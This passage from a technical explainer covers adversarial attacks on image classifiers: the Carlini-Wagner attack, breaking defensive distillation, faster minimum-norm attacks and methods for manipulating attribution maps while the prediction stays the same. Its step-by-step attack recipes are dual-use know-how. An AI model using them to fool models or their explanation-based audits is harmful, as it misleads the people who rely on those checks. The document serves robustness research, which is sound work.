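where $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ is the vector of weights. This perturbation lowers the score by $c \lVert w \rVert_2^2 / 2 = 2.625c$, starting from 0.6. A binary search between 0.1 and 0.5 goes as follows:

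| $c$ | $L_2$ length of $\delta$ | Score | Label flips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.115 | 0.34 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.262 | 0.00 | yes |
| 0.3 | 0.262 | 0.00 | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.229 | 0.08 | no |
| 0.25 | 0.262 | 0.00 | yes |
| 0.225 | 0.258 | 0.01 | no |

The search converges to $c = 0.6 / 2.625 \approx 0.229$, where $\delta \approx (-0.229, 0.114, -0.057)$ and the perturbed input lies on the boundary between the labels. This perturbation has length 0.262, the shortest possible. For a larger $c$ the exact optimum stays at the same point, because the penalty is flat beyond the boundary. With a neural network, however, a large $c$ can send the first steps in a direction that reaches the label quickly but farther from the original input.

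The $L_\infty$ PGD attack on the same model, with a budget of 0.2, ended at a score of −0.10 and an $L_2$ length of 0.346. C&W finds a shorter perturbation, but it changes the first feature by 0.229, more than PGD's budget allows. Raising $\kappa$ to 0.1 pushes C&W past the boundary to the same score of −0.10, and the length rises to 0.306.

### The L0 and L∞ versions

The number of changed features has no useful slope, so the $L_0$ version runs the $L_2$ attack repeatedly. At first, the $L_2$ attack can change every feature. After each successful run, the $L_0$ version multiplies each feature's change by the slope of $g$ to estimate how much that feature contributed, then fixes the lowest-contributing feature at its original value. It stops when the $L_2$ attack fails. Each run starts from the previous solution, which saves most of the computation.

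In the three-feature model, the features contribute 0.457, 0.114 and 0.029 to the 0.6 fall in the score. The attack freezes the third feature and then the second, leaving only the first to change, by −0.3. This lowers the $L_0$ norm from 3 to 1 but raises the $L_2$ length from 0.262 to 0.3.

The $L_\infty$ norm has a slope, but only with respect to the largest change. If two features have changed by nearly the same amount, the optimiser shrinks the larger change while the other grows, and on the next step they swap places. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold $\tau$:

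$$\min_\delta\ c \cdot g(x + \delta) + \sum_i \max\big(|\delta_i| - \tau,\ 0\big)$$

The threshold starts at 1. Whenever all the changes are below it, the attack lowers it by 10% and runs again. For the three-feature model, the last threshold that works is $0.9^{16} \approx 0.185$, close to the smallest possible $L_\infty$ change of 0.171.

Both versions start with a tiny $c$, such as $10^{-4}$, and double it until the attack succeeds, instead of using binary search.

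### Seven losses compared

Carlini and Wagner chose the margin of the logits after testing seven candidates for $g$ with each of the three ways of keeping pixels valid. For each combination they attacked 1,000 MNIST instances, with 20 search steps for $c$ and 10,000 Adam iterations per step. The table gives the average $L_2$ length for randomly chosen target labels, with the success rate in brackets. The averages cover successful attacks only, so a low figure next to a low success rate means little. ("Softplus" is a smooth version of cutting a function off at zero.)

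| Loss | Change of variables | Clipping in the objective | Clipping after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| Gap in probabilities, cut off at zero | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| Gap in probabilities, softplus | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability, cut off at zero | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
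| A logarithm of the target's probability (formula misprinted) | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| Gap in logits, cut off at zero | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| Gap in logits, softplus | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

With the logit losses, the tanh change of variables did no better than clipping after each step, so it is less essential to the attack than its fame suggests. The choice of loss mattered more. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer, which seems inconsistent with their own figures. Cross-entropy always succeeded, with perturbations about 25% longer than those from the gap in logits, whereas the three losses built directly on probabilities often failed.

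Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that no single $c$ works for a loss whose slope changes enormously between the clean image and the adversarial example. At the clean image, the target's probability is almost zero and hardly responds to small changes, so $c$ has to be huge before the optimiser moves. Closer to the target class, the slope grows exponentially, so the loss multiplied by the huge $c$ far outweighs the size term, and the optimiser moves quickly towards the target label. They measured an average slope of about $2^{-20}$ at the clean image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. For the loss based on 0.5 minus the target's probability, the search chose an average $c$ of a million. The target's logit, by contrast, changes almost linearly between the two images, so one value of $c$ works throughout.

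This argument fits the probability losses well but cross-entropy less well, because the logarithm cancels most of the flatness. The slope of $-\log p_t$ with respect to the target's logit is $p_t - 1$, which is close to −1 at the clean image. The argument would still apply if $p_t$ rounded to exactly 0 before the program took its logarithm. Otherwise, it is unclear why cross-entropy gives longer perturbations.

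The $L_0$ and $L_2$ versions of C&W found perturbations two to ten times smaller than the best earlier methods did. All three versions succeeded every time, whereas FGSM succeeded 2% of the time for random target labels on ImageNet. The $L_\infty$ version could produce any target label by flipping only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Its advantage over the iterative gradient sign method, PGD's immediate predecessor, was much smaller. On CIFAR-10, the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.013 for C&W and 0.014 for the older attack. The older attack did better for the easiest target labels (0.0078 against 0.0092) and ran about ten times faster.

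### Breaking defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner built the attack to test defensive distillation, one of the few defences that seemed to work at the time. Papernot and colleagues, who invented the defence, had reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

The defence divides every logit by a number $T$, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. It has four steps:

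1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as $T = 100$.
2. Run it on the training data, still at that temperature, and record the probabilities it gives to all the classes.
3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, with those probabilities as its labels.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

The protection came from a numerical side effect, although the richer labels were meant to keep the second network from overfitting and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples lie. During training the network learns to produce larger logits to compensate for the division by 100, and step 4 removes that division. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average for the ordinary network and 482 for the distilled one. At that scale the gradients vanish, as they do for the model whose owner multiplied its logits by 200.

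The margin is computed from the logits, before the softmax, so its gradient does not vanish. All three C&W attacks succeeded on every image tested against distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Raising the distillation temperature $T$ reduced an earlier attack's success rate from 91% at $T = 1$ to 24% at $T = 5$ and 0.5% at $T = 100$, but the average perturbation distance C&W needed on MNIST had almost no correlation with $T$ (−0.05).

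Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no robustness. That is fair as a verdict on security, though distillation did increase the attack's average $L_2$ perturbation for random targets, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients, by creating adversarial examples on an undefended network and transferring them. An adversarial example for one model often fools another. Carlini and Wagner suspected that raising the confidence setting $\kappa$, which makes the first model misclassify the example more confidently, would make transfer more reliable. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data, the share of adversarial examples that transferred rose steadily with $\kappa$ and was close to 100% at $\kappa = 20$. From an ordinary network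 to a distilled one, it took $\kappa = 40$ to reach 100%.

### Faster minimum-norm attacks

C&W's weakness is the amount of computation it needs. A search with 20 values of $c$ and 10,000 iterations for each takes about 400,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. Shorter runs are still slow. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, found that attacking the MNIST test set with 1,000 C&W iterations took about 100 times longer than training the small networks under attack.

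*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) attributes the problem to the need to tune $c$ for every image. Newer attacks avoid $c$ by searching for the smallest perturbation, as C&W does, with PGD's steps and a budget that changes during the search. Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN, 2019) does this for the $L_2$ norm. It takes a gradient step, rescales the perturbation to the current budget, then shrinks the budget if the label has changed and enlarges it if not.

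Pintor and colleagues' fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends the idea to the $L_0$, $L_1$ (the sum of the absolute changes) and $L_\infty$ norms. Like C&W, it uses the logit margin as its loss. Until it finds its first adversarial example, it sets the budget by treating the network as linear and dividing the margin by the length of the gradient. For the three-feature model, this gives the exact answer, 0.262, in one step. A real network needs more steps, and the budget then swings around the boundary by smaller and smaller amounts.

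Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They scored each attack by how close it came to the smallest perturbation that any of them found, so 100% means it matched the best on every image. DDN ranked first under $L_2$ on both CIFAR-10 (92.9%) and ImageNet. C&W wasn't in the top five under any norm, and its $L_\infty$ version was among the five worst on CIFAR-10, with 62.5%.

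The pass limit puts C&W at a disadvantage because its usual settings call for far more steps, so these scores measure its performance on a small computing budget. The $L_2$ version could still be competitive. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, its best implementation scored 95.5%, against 96.6% for DDN, in about the same running time. On a network with a certified defence, it scored 60%, against 89% for DDN. C&W's score also depended heavily on the software, ranging from 45% to 95% on one model across the libraries that Cinà and colleagues tested.

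Few of the strongest attacks in this comparison used Adam. Nearly all of them reduced the step size over time and normalised the gradient, so that the length of a step didn't depend on how steep the loss was.

The field has since moved towards combining several of these attacks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) pooled seven minimum-norm attacks, including DDN, FMN and a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD, but not C&W. They chose combinations on one set of defended models and tested them on 13 others. At AutoAttack's standard $L_2$ budgets, a combination using 12,000 passes per image left the models 1.5 percentage points less accurate on average than AutoAttack did. Under $L_\infty$, AutoAttack left them 0.2 points less accurate than the combination did.

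Scionis and colleagues also found that the ranking of defences can change with the perturbation budget. When they ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences by accuracy under $L_2$ AutoAttack, 17 moved by at least five places as the budget varied. But every attack in their pool relies on gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients would look more robust than it is.

### What "C&W" means in recent papers

The original attack is still a common benchmark, although faster attacks exist. *QShield* (2026) describes the $L_2$ version as one of the most effective white-box attacks and a recommended first choice for evaluating defences. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses it alongside AutoAttack, and *AdvScan* (2026) tests a detector of adversarial examples on FGSM, PGD and C&W.

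Settings for the Carlini-Wagner attack vary so much that results from different papers may not be comparable. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) runs the attack for 10 steps, whereas Carlini and Wagner used 10,000, and the number of search steps for $c$ determines the attack's strength. Such a short run can easily miss small perturbations and make the model look more robust than it is.

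Some papers also use the name "Carlini-Wagner" for a fixed-budget attack. *SDM* (2026) runs "C&W" under the $L_\infty$ norm with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, the same settings as for PGD, and each run takes a similar amount of computation. This is presumably PGD with the margin of the logits as its loss. It has no size term to minimise and no $c$ to search for, so unlike the original attack, it doesn't look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds.

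## How is an explanation put in the place of the class label?

The fixed-budget attacks now named after Carlini and Wagner combine their loss with PGD's steps. This works because both attacks have parts that can be swapped. PGD needs a loss with a usable gradient and a constraint with an easy projection. C&W needs a distance to minimise and a penalty that becomes zero once the attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner state their problem for a general distance before choosing three norms. An attacker can build any of these parts from the attribution map $\phi(x)$.

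### One objective for both aims

Most attacks on explanations minimise a sum of two terms. With $x' = x + \delta$, the general problem is

$$\min_\delta\ \ell_{\text{pred}}(x') + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{exp}}(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ x' \in [0,1]^n$$

The prediction term $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is small when the model's output is the one the attacker wants. The explanation term $\ell_{\text{exp}}$ does the same for the map, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The choice of targets and signs determines the kind of attack:

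| Aim | Prediction term | Explanation term |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the label, keep the map | $-\log p_t(x')$ | $\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert_2^2$ |
| Flip the label, produce a chosen map | $-\log p_t(x')$ | $\lVert \phi(x') - m \rVert_2^2$ |
| Keep the output, produce a chosen map | $\lVert p(x') - p(x) \rVert_2^2$ | $\lVert \phi(x') - m \rVert_2^2$ |
| Keep the output, produce any different map | $\lVert p(x') - p(x) \rVert_2^2$ | $-\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert_2^2$ |

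Here $p$ is the list of class probabilities, $t$ is the wrong label and $m$ is a map that the attacker picks, such as the map of a different image. Zhang and colleagues use the first two objectives, and *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) uses the third. An explanation method normally explains the label the model gives, so an attacker who wants to flip the label has to control the map for $t$ rather than the map for the original label.

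Ghorbani and colleagues define three alternatives to squared distance as the attack's objective: reducing the share of importance held by the $k$ features that originally ranked highest, increasing the share inside a region the attacker picks, or moving the map's centre of mass as far as possible. They measure success partly by top-$k$ intersection, but this is a count and has no useful gradient, so the attack needs a smoother substitute.

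Their attack also has no prediction term. It takes signed steps on the explanation term and returns the most altered map among the steps that kept the original label. This is possible because the clean input already has the right label. An attacker who wants to flip the label starts from an input that fails the label condition, and so needs a term that pushes towards $t$.

### Fixed budget or penalty

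In the PGD form, the combined loss replaces the cross-entropy and everything else stays the same. With $s$ counting the steps, the update is

$$x^{s+1} = \Pi\Big(x^s - \alpha\, \text{sign}\, \nabla_x \big[\ell_{\text{pred}}(x^s) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{exp}}(x^s)\big]\Big)$$

The C&W form replaces the budget with a size term:

$$\min_\delta\ \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c\, \ell_{\text{pred}}(x') + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{exp}}(x')$$

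This form has two weights to tune, $c$ and $\lambda$, and a binary search can set only one at a time. That may be why the PGD form is more common in attacks on explanations.

Zhang and colleagues implemented both. Their PGD version has an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and a step size of 1/255. Their penalty version uses Adam and shifts pixels to new positions instead of changing their values, so its size term measures how much neighbouring pixels' shifts differ.

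Dombrowski and colleagues set no budget for the perturbation, and their loss has no term for its size, although keeping it small is one of their stated goals. Their manipulated images stayed close to the originals, presumably because gradient descent took small steps from the original image, but the objective does not guarantee this.

### Replacing the distance

Another option is to leave the label penalty alone and change what counts as a small perturbation. Watson and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, a paper on detecting adversarial examples from their explanations, proposed making PGD and C&W minimise the change in SHAP values instead of the change in features. For C&W the substitution is direct:

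$$\min_\delta\ \lVert \phi(x + \delta) - \phi(x) \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot g(x + \delta)$$

In the three-feature model with a fixed reference, a change of $\delta_i$ in a feature changes its SHAP value by $w_i \delta_i$. To bring the score from 0.6 down to the boundary, these changes must add up to −0.6, and the sum of their squares is smallest when each is −0.2. Dividing by the weights (2, −1, 0.5) gives the perturbation:

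| Distance minimised | $\delta$ | $L_2$ change in features | $L_2$ change in SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | (−0.229, 0.114, −0.057) | 0.262 | 0.472 |
| SHAP values | (−0.1, 0.2, −0.4) | 0.458 | 0.346 |

The new attack moves the third feature the most because that feature has the smallest weight, so a large change to it barely affects the attributions. On an image, the attack would similarly tend to make large changes to unimportant pixels, which a person might notice. A practical version would therefore also need to limit the size of the perturbation, which leads back to the two-term objective.

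The substitution is harder for PGD, which caps a distance instead of minimising it. After each step, the attacker would have to find the nearest input whose SHAP values are within $\varepsilon$ of the original ones. For a linear model and the $L_\infty$ norm, those inputs form a box that extends $\varepsilon / |w_i|$ in both directions along feature $i$, so the projection is easy. For a neural network, no formula gives the nearest point. The workable alternative is to put the SHAP distance into the loss and keep the ordinary norm ball.

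### The missing second derivative

To take a step on the explanation term, the attacker needs to know how the map responds to small changes in the input. If the map is itself a gradient, this means differentiating the network twice. For $\phi = \nabla f$ and a target map $m$,

$$\nabla_x \lVert \phi(x) - m \rVert_2^2 = 2H(x)\,\big(\phi(x) - m\big), \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}$$

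Most image classifiers use the activation function $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, whose slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. A network of such units is linear in pieces. Its gradient is constant inside each piece and jumps at the borders, so $H$ is zero almost everywhere and the explanation term gives PGD no direction. (This holds exactly for logits. If the map uses probabilities, the softmax adds some curvature, which fades as the model becomes more confident.)

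A function of two features shows that the map can still be very fragile. Let

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$$

which is just the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$. At (0.6, 0.5) the output is 0.6 and the gradient map is (1, 0). At (0.5, 0.6) the output is still 0.6, but the map is (0, 1). A change of 0.1 to each feature reverses the explanation, yet $H$ is zero at both points, so PGD started at either one would never move. The problem resembles the model that rounds its inputs: the target of the attack exists, but the gradient doesn't lead to it.

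The usual remedy is to replace every ReLU during the attack with a smooth function, softplus:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

The parameter $\beta$ controls how sharply the function bends at zero. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU. At (0.6, 0.5), the example behaves as follows:

| Activation | Gradient map | Slope of the first attribution along $x_1$ |
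|---|---|---|
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.25 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | (0.73, 0.27) | 1.97 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 100$ | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.005 |
| ReLU | (1, 0) | 0 |

If $\beta$ is small, the attacker optimises against a map that differs from the real one, but if it is large, the slope almost vanishes. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore raise $\beta$ from 10 to 100, multiplying it by a constant factor at each step, which gave slightly better results than a fixed value. For DenseNet-121 they had to raise it from 30 to 300, because at lower values the smoothed network's maps didn't resemble the original's.

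The attacker uses the smoothed network only to search for the image, then judges the attack by the image's effect on the original ReLU network. Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. both found that images optimised on the smoothed network also worked on the original.

Zhang and colleagues smooth less of the network. They replace only the slope of ReLU, and only in the backward pass, much as Athalye and colleagues did to get past rounding. Their substitute differs noticeably from the true slope only for inputs within a few hundredths of zero, and it worked much better than the other replacement they tried, a sigmoid curve.

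Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP have a weaker form of the problem. Each attribution contains the factor $x_i - r_i$, which changes with the input even where the network's gradients don't. For a linear model, the gradient map is constant, but the integrated-gradients attribution of feature $i$ changes with $x_i$ at a rate equal to the feature's weight, $w_i$. In a ReLU network, an attacker who skips the smoothing can still use the part of the attribution's slope that comes from this factor, but misses the part that comes from the input's effect on the network's gradients.

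### Maps built from activations

Attacking class activation maps requires no second derivative, because the activations they add up have ordinary first derivatives with respect to the input. Grad-CAM's weights come from gradients, so the weights' derivatives vanish in a ReLU network, but the activations still change with the input, and Zhang and colleagues found this sufficient for the attack. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes relevance backwards from the output, layer by layer, in proportion to what each neuron contributed. Its rules don't depend explicitly on ReLU's second derivative either, and Dombrowski and colleagues saw no benefit from raising $\beta$ gradually when they attacked it.

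The mask-predicting network in RTS is also differentiable end to end, but Zhang and colleagues' direct attack on its output often failed. Much of the mask depends on the encoder, the part of the network that turns the image into features, and the final mask alone gave the attack too little guidance. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a third term to the loss that pulls the encoder's output towards its output for the target class.

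### When the explanation is itself a search

Fong and Vedaldi's method runs an optimisation to find a mask, so there is no formula for the attacker to differentiate. Write $\ell_{\text{map}}(m; x)$ for the quantity that the mask search minimises and $m_t$ for the mask the attacker wants. The attack then has one optimisation inside another, a bilevel problem:

$$\min_{x'}\ \ell_{\text{pred}}(x') + \lambda \lVert m^*(x') - m_t \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{where} \quad m^*(x') = \arg\min_m \ell_{\text{map}}(m; x')$$

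Solving it exactly would mean repeating the whole mask search after every small change to the image. Zhang and colleagues alternate between the two problems instead:

1. Start with the clean image and its true mask.
2. Improve the mask for the current image with a few gradient steps on $\ell_{\text{map}}$ (four by default).
3. Compute, without keeping it, where a further step of size $\xi$ would take the mask: $m - \xi \nabla_m \ell_{\text{map}}(m; x')$.
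4. Change the image to lower the attack's loss, using this predicted mask in the explanation term.
5. Repeat from step 2. Every 50 rounds, run the full mask search and replace the running estimate, which otherwise drifts away from the true mask.

Step 3 is essential because the explanation term would be constant if the attacker held the mask fixed while changing the image. The predicted mask depends on the image through $\nabla_m \ell_{\text{map}}$, so differentiating the mask with respect to the image shows how the mask search would respond to a change in the image.

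Zhang and colleagues prove that this points in roughly the right direction, assuming that $\ell_{\text{map}}$ is smooth and has a unique minimum near the current mask. They acknowledge that the real function isn't smooth enough, so the main evidence for the method is its results.

### SHAP and LIME by sampling

Sampling-based methods treat the model as a black box. LIME makes several hundred copies of the input with random features switched off, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a weighted linear model to the results. The coefficients are the attributions. KernelSHAP does the same with weights chosen so that the coefficients approximate SHAP values.

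These maps vary from run to run. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) explained the same inputs several times for four security classifiers. On average, two runs of SHAP shared 26% of their top ten features for an Android malware detector, 41% for a PDF malware detector and 44% for a detector of vulnerable source code. For a classifier that reads raw Android bytecode, the overlap among the top 50 features was below 1%. Gradients, integrated gradients and LRP gave identical maps every time.

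An attacker with white-box access can draw the random copies once and keep them. Each fitted coefficient is then a fixed weighted sum of the model's outputs, so its gradient requires no second derivative. But a checker will draw different copies, so the attacker has to average over many draws, as when attacking a randomised defence. Because of the same noise, the checker can't treat a difference between two maps as suspicious unless it is larger than the difference between two runs on the same input.

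The attacker can use less computation by optimising against a differentiable approximation such as GradientSHAP, though the result may not carry over to the sampled version. An attacker who can't obtain gradients can still use a query-based search. Baniecki and Biecek list two attacks on image explanations, by Tamam and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, that use genetic algorithms. Such an algorithm keeps a population of perturbed inputs, discards those that score badly on the objective, and recombines and mutates the rest.

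Any query-based attack is slow because it requires many explanations. In Warnecke and colleagues' tests, one SHAP explanation took 0.43 seconds for the PDF detector, which has 135 features. Estimating the slope of the explanation term by changing one feature at a time would therefore take about a minute per attack step, or 16 hours for 1,000 steps.

### Computing cost

Attacks on gradient-based explanations are faster but still take far more computation than ordinary PGD. Dombrowski and colleagues approximate integrated gradients with 30 gradient evaluations and run the attack for 500 steps, or 15,000 evaluations per image. The attack must also differentiate each of these evaluations. Ghorbani and colleagues use 300 steps with 100 evaluations each, which doubles the total. Computing a 30-evaluation explanation at every iteration of C&W's full schedule would take six million evaluations, not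 counting any search for $\lambda$.

Zhang and colleagues save some computation with a warm start. They run about 400 steps of ordinary PGD to get near inputs with the wrong label, then add the explanation term.

### Balancing the two terms

The gradients of the two terms often have opposite signs for a given feature. Because $L_\infty$ PGD uses only the sign of the total gradient, the term with the larger gradient after weighting by $\lambda$ sets the direction of the whole step. If the prediction term has a slope of 0.5 for some pixel and the explanation term has a slope of −0.2, the prediction term sets the direction at $\lambda = 1$ and the explanation term sets it at $\lambda = 3$. If $\lambda$ is too small, the map still looks wrong, and if it is too large, the label may not flip.

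The weight $\lambda$ has no standard value, since the right one depends on the scale of the maps. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.007 for gradient maps and 0.204 for CAM on ImageNet, but 0.02 for CAM on a skin cancer classifier. Dombrowski and colleagues give their two terms weights of $10^{11}$ and $10^6$. These weights are large because each map sums to 1 over about 50,000 pixels, so the squared differences between maps are tiny.

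A fixed $\lambda$, like C&W's $c$, works only if the loss terms stay comparable throughout the search, and with cross-entropy they may not. When Zhang and colleagues attacked gradient maps, the model sometimes became so confident in the wrong label that the gradient of the prediction term vanished and the search stalled. They fixed this by aiming for a probability slightly below 1, so the loss rises again if the model becomes overconfident. The $\kappa$ in C&W's margin penalty is a similar safeguard.

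For the mask search, they handle the two terms separately. Each round first updates the image for the prediction, then updates it for the explanation, using the largest step that keeps the model's confidence above a threshold.

### Features that can't change by a small amount

Gradient-based attacks rely on small changes to each feature, which are possible for pixels but not for much security data. The Android malware detector in Warnecke and colleagues' study records each property of an app, such as a requested permission, as 0 or 1, so the smallest possible change is 1. An $L_\infty$ budget below 1 allows no changes, while a budget of 1 allows any change, so it makes more sense to measure the number of changed features ($L_0$). Rounding the result of a C&W attack to 0 or 1 would undo every change smaller than 0.5.

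Discrete features also prevent an attack from spreading a small change across the attributions. Suppose the features of the three-feature model can only be 0 or 1, and the input is (1, 0, 0). The score is 1.6, and the SHAP values with a zero reference are (2, 0, 0). The label flips only if the first feature becomes 0, which lowers its SHAP value by the full 2, so the change can't be divided evenly among the three attributions as it was earlier.

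In program code, the features also depend on one another. Warnecke and colleagues expected that applying existing attacks directly to instructions or source code would mostly produce programs that are broken or behave incorrectly. They thought the attacks could be adapted, but that this needed more research. Baniecki and Biecek's survey includes later attempts, such as Kuppa and Le-Khac's attack on explanations for PDF and Android classifiers and Sinha and colleagues' attack on text. Discrete features therefore make attacks harder but don't rule them out.

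## Can the explanation be changed while the prediction stays the same?

With white-box access to image classifiers, researchers have moved attribution maps onto irrelevant parts of a picture, and even made one picture's map match another's, with almost no effect on the model's output. The evidence for black-box attacks is weaker, because random noise does surprisingly well in comparison. For tabular data, the best-known attacks on SHAP values change something other than the input. Researchers also disagree about what these attacks prove, since an accurate explanation of a fragile model ought to change when the model's behaviour does.

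### Attacks compared with random noise

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. They targeted three explanation methods: gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation at a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels. Each step of the attack changed every pixel by 0.5 on the 0–255 scale. For comparison, they also changed every pixel up or down at random by the maximum the attack allowed.

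The random changes alone changed the explanation maps a lot. At a budget of 8, the original and perturbed maps shared on average less than 30% of their 1,000 most important pixels, whichever explanation method produced them. Two unrelated maps of 50,000 pixels would share about 2%. But the maps kept their overall shape, because the noise mostly moved importance around within small areas. A low top-1,000 overlap is therefore weak evidence that a person would see a different explanation.

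The optimised attacks on the top-$k$ pixels and on the map's centre of mass reduced overlap and rank correlation by similar amounts, and by far more than noise did. The centre-of-mass attack changed how the maps looked the most. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack. In every case the label stayed the same, and the model's confidence barely changed.

The targeted attack concentrates importance in a region the attacker chooses, so Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate it with examples instead of averages. In one example, SqueezeNet correctly labels a picture as a trailer truck. After a perturbation with a budget of 8, all three explanation methods highlight a cloud above the truck.

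They also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by estimating how much each training example contributed to it. The model was a network trained on 1,000 images to tell roses from sunflowers. After a single gradient-sign step with a budget of 8, only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five on average. Random noise of about the same size lowered the rank correlation only to 0.8, so the gap between attack and noise is much clearer here.

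### Why small perturbations have large effects

Ghorbani and colleagues' explanation is that images have many dimensions and networks are nonlinear. No perturbation can change a linear model's gradient map. The simplest model with a changeable gradient applies a curved function $q$ to a weighted sum, $f(x) = q(w^\top x)$. A small perturbation $\delta$ then changes each feature's attribution, relative to its original value, by approximately

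$$\frac{q''(w^\top x)}{q'(w^\top x)}\; w^\top \delta$$

If the attacker moves every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w^\top \delta$ equals $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, the same sum of small changes that makes FGSM effective against labels. If $w$ has Euclidean length 1 and its $n$ weights are equal in magnitude, this sum is $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, which grows with the number of features.

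The one-unit model doesn't fully account for altered explanations. The relative change is the same for every feature, so the ranking stays the same, and the effect disappears when the map is scaled to sum to 1, as Ghorbani and colleagues' maps are. The perturbation is also the one that changes the prediction fastest. A network with several units avoids both problems. Its gradient is a mixture of the units' weight vectors, and a perturbation that makes one unit steeper and another flatter changes the proportions of the mixture. Ghorbani and colleagues show for a two-layer network that the direction that most changes the explanation can differ from the one that most changes the prediction, which leaves room to change the explanation while keeping the prediction the same.

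The results on CIFAR-10 fit the argument about dimensions. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 numbers each, compared with roughly 150,000 for an ImageNet image, and their maps were harder to change. But the two experiments also used different networks, so the number of dimensions may not fully explain the difference.

### Making the map match a chosen target

Pushing a map away from its starting point is easier than making it look like something in particular. Dombrowski and colleagues attempted the harder task with six explanation methods:

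- gradients
- gradient × input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value
- integrated gradients
- guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)
- pattern attribution, which multiplies the network's weights by patterns learned from data before passing signals back.

For each method, they ran 100 attacks on VGG-16, an older convolutional network. Each attack used two random ImageNet pictures, one to supply the target map and one to alter. In one example, the map for a picture of a dog shows the outline of a cat.

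No label changed in any run, and the median change in the output was around 0.001 for every method. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets on three similarity measures, and the manipulated pictures closely resembled the originals. Gradient maps were about as easy to manipulate on three other networks (ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121). A test on CIFAR-10 covered only LRP.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that an attacker can produce any map, and Sarpong and Commey treat this as well documented. The measured results support a narrower claim, because every target in them was the map of another photograph. Dombrowski and colleagues also show a picture whose map spells out a message that the explanation was manipulated, which suggests that artificial targets can work too. But one example doesn't establish that an attacker can produce every map, especially under a strict limit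 on the perturbation, which these attacks didn't have.

### How far can the map move?

Dombrowski and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a gradient map can change. The inputs with exactly the same output as the original form a surface, and the gradient at any point on it is perpendicular to the surface. An attacker who moves along the surface keeps the output constant, but the direction of the gradient changes only as fast as the surface bends. On a circle of radius $R$, the perpendicular turns by $s/R$ radians over a distance $s$, so the curvature is $1/R$. A surface in many dimensions can have a different curvature in each direction, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest in absolute value.

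Let $h(x) = \nabla f(x) / \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert_2$ be the gradient map scaled to length 1, which preserves the relative importance of the features. For two nearby inputs $p$ and $p'$ with the same output, the theorem states that

$$\lVert h(p) - h(p') \rVert_2 \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p') \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d(p, p')$$

Here $d(p, p')$ is the length of the shortest path between the inputs along the surface, which can be much longer than the straight line between them. The network has softplus units of sharpness $\beta$, and $C$ depends on its weights and on how small its gradient gets nearby. The proof has three steps:

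1. The second derivatives of a softplus network are at most $\beta$ times a constant that depends on the weights.
2. The curvature of the surface is the second derivative along it divided by the length of the gradient. This gives a limit on the curvature as long as the gradient isn't close to zero.
3. Adding up the turning along the shortest path limits the total change in the map.

The function that returns the larger of two features shows how tight the limit is. With a softplus unit in place of its ReLU, the inputs (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6) still have equal outputs:

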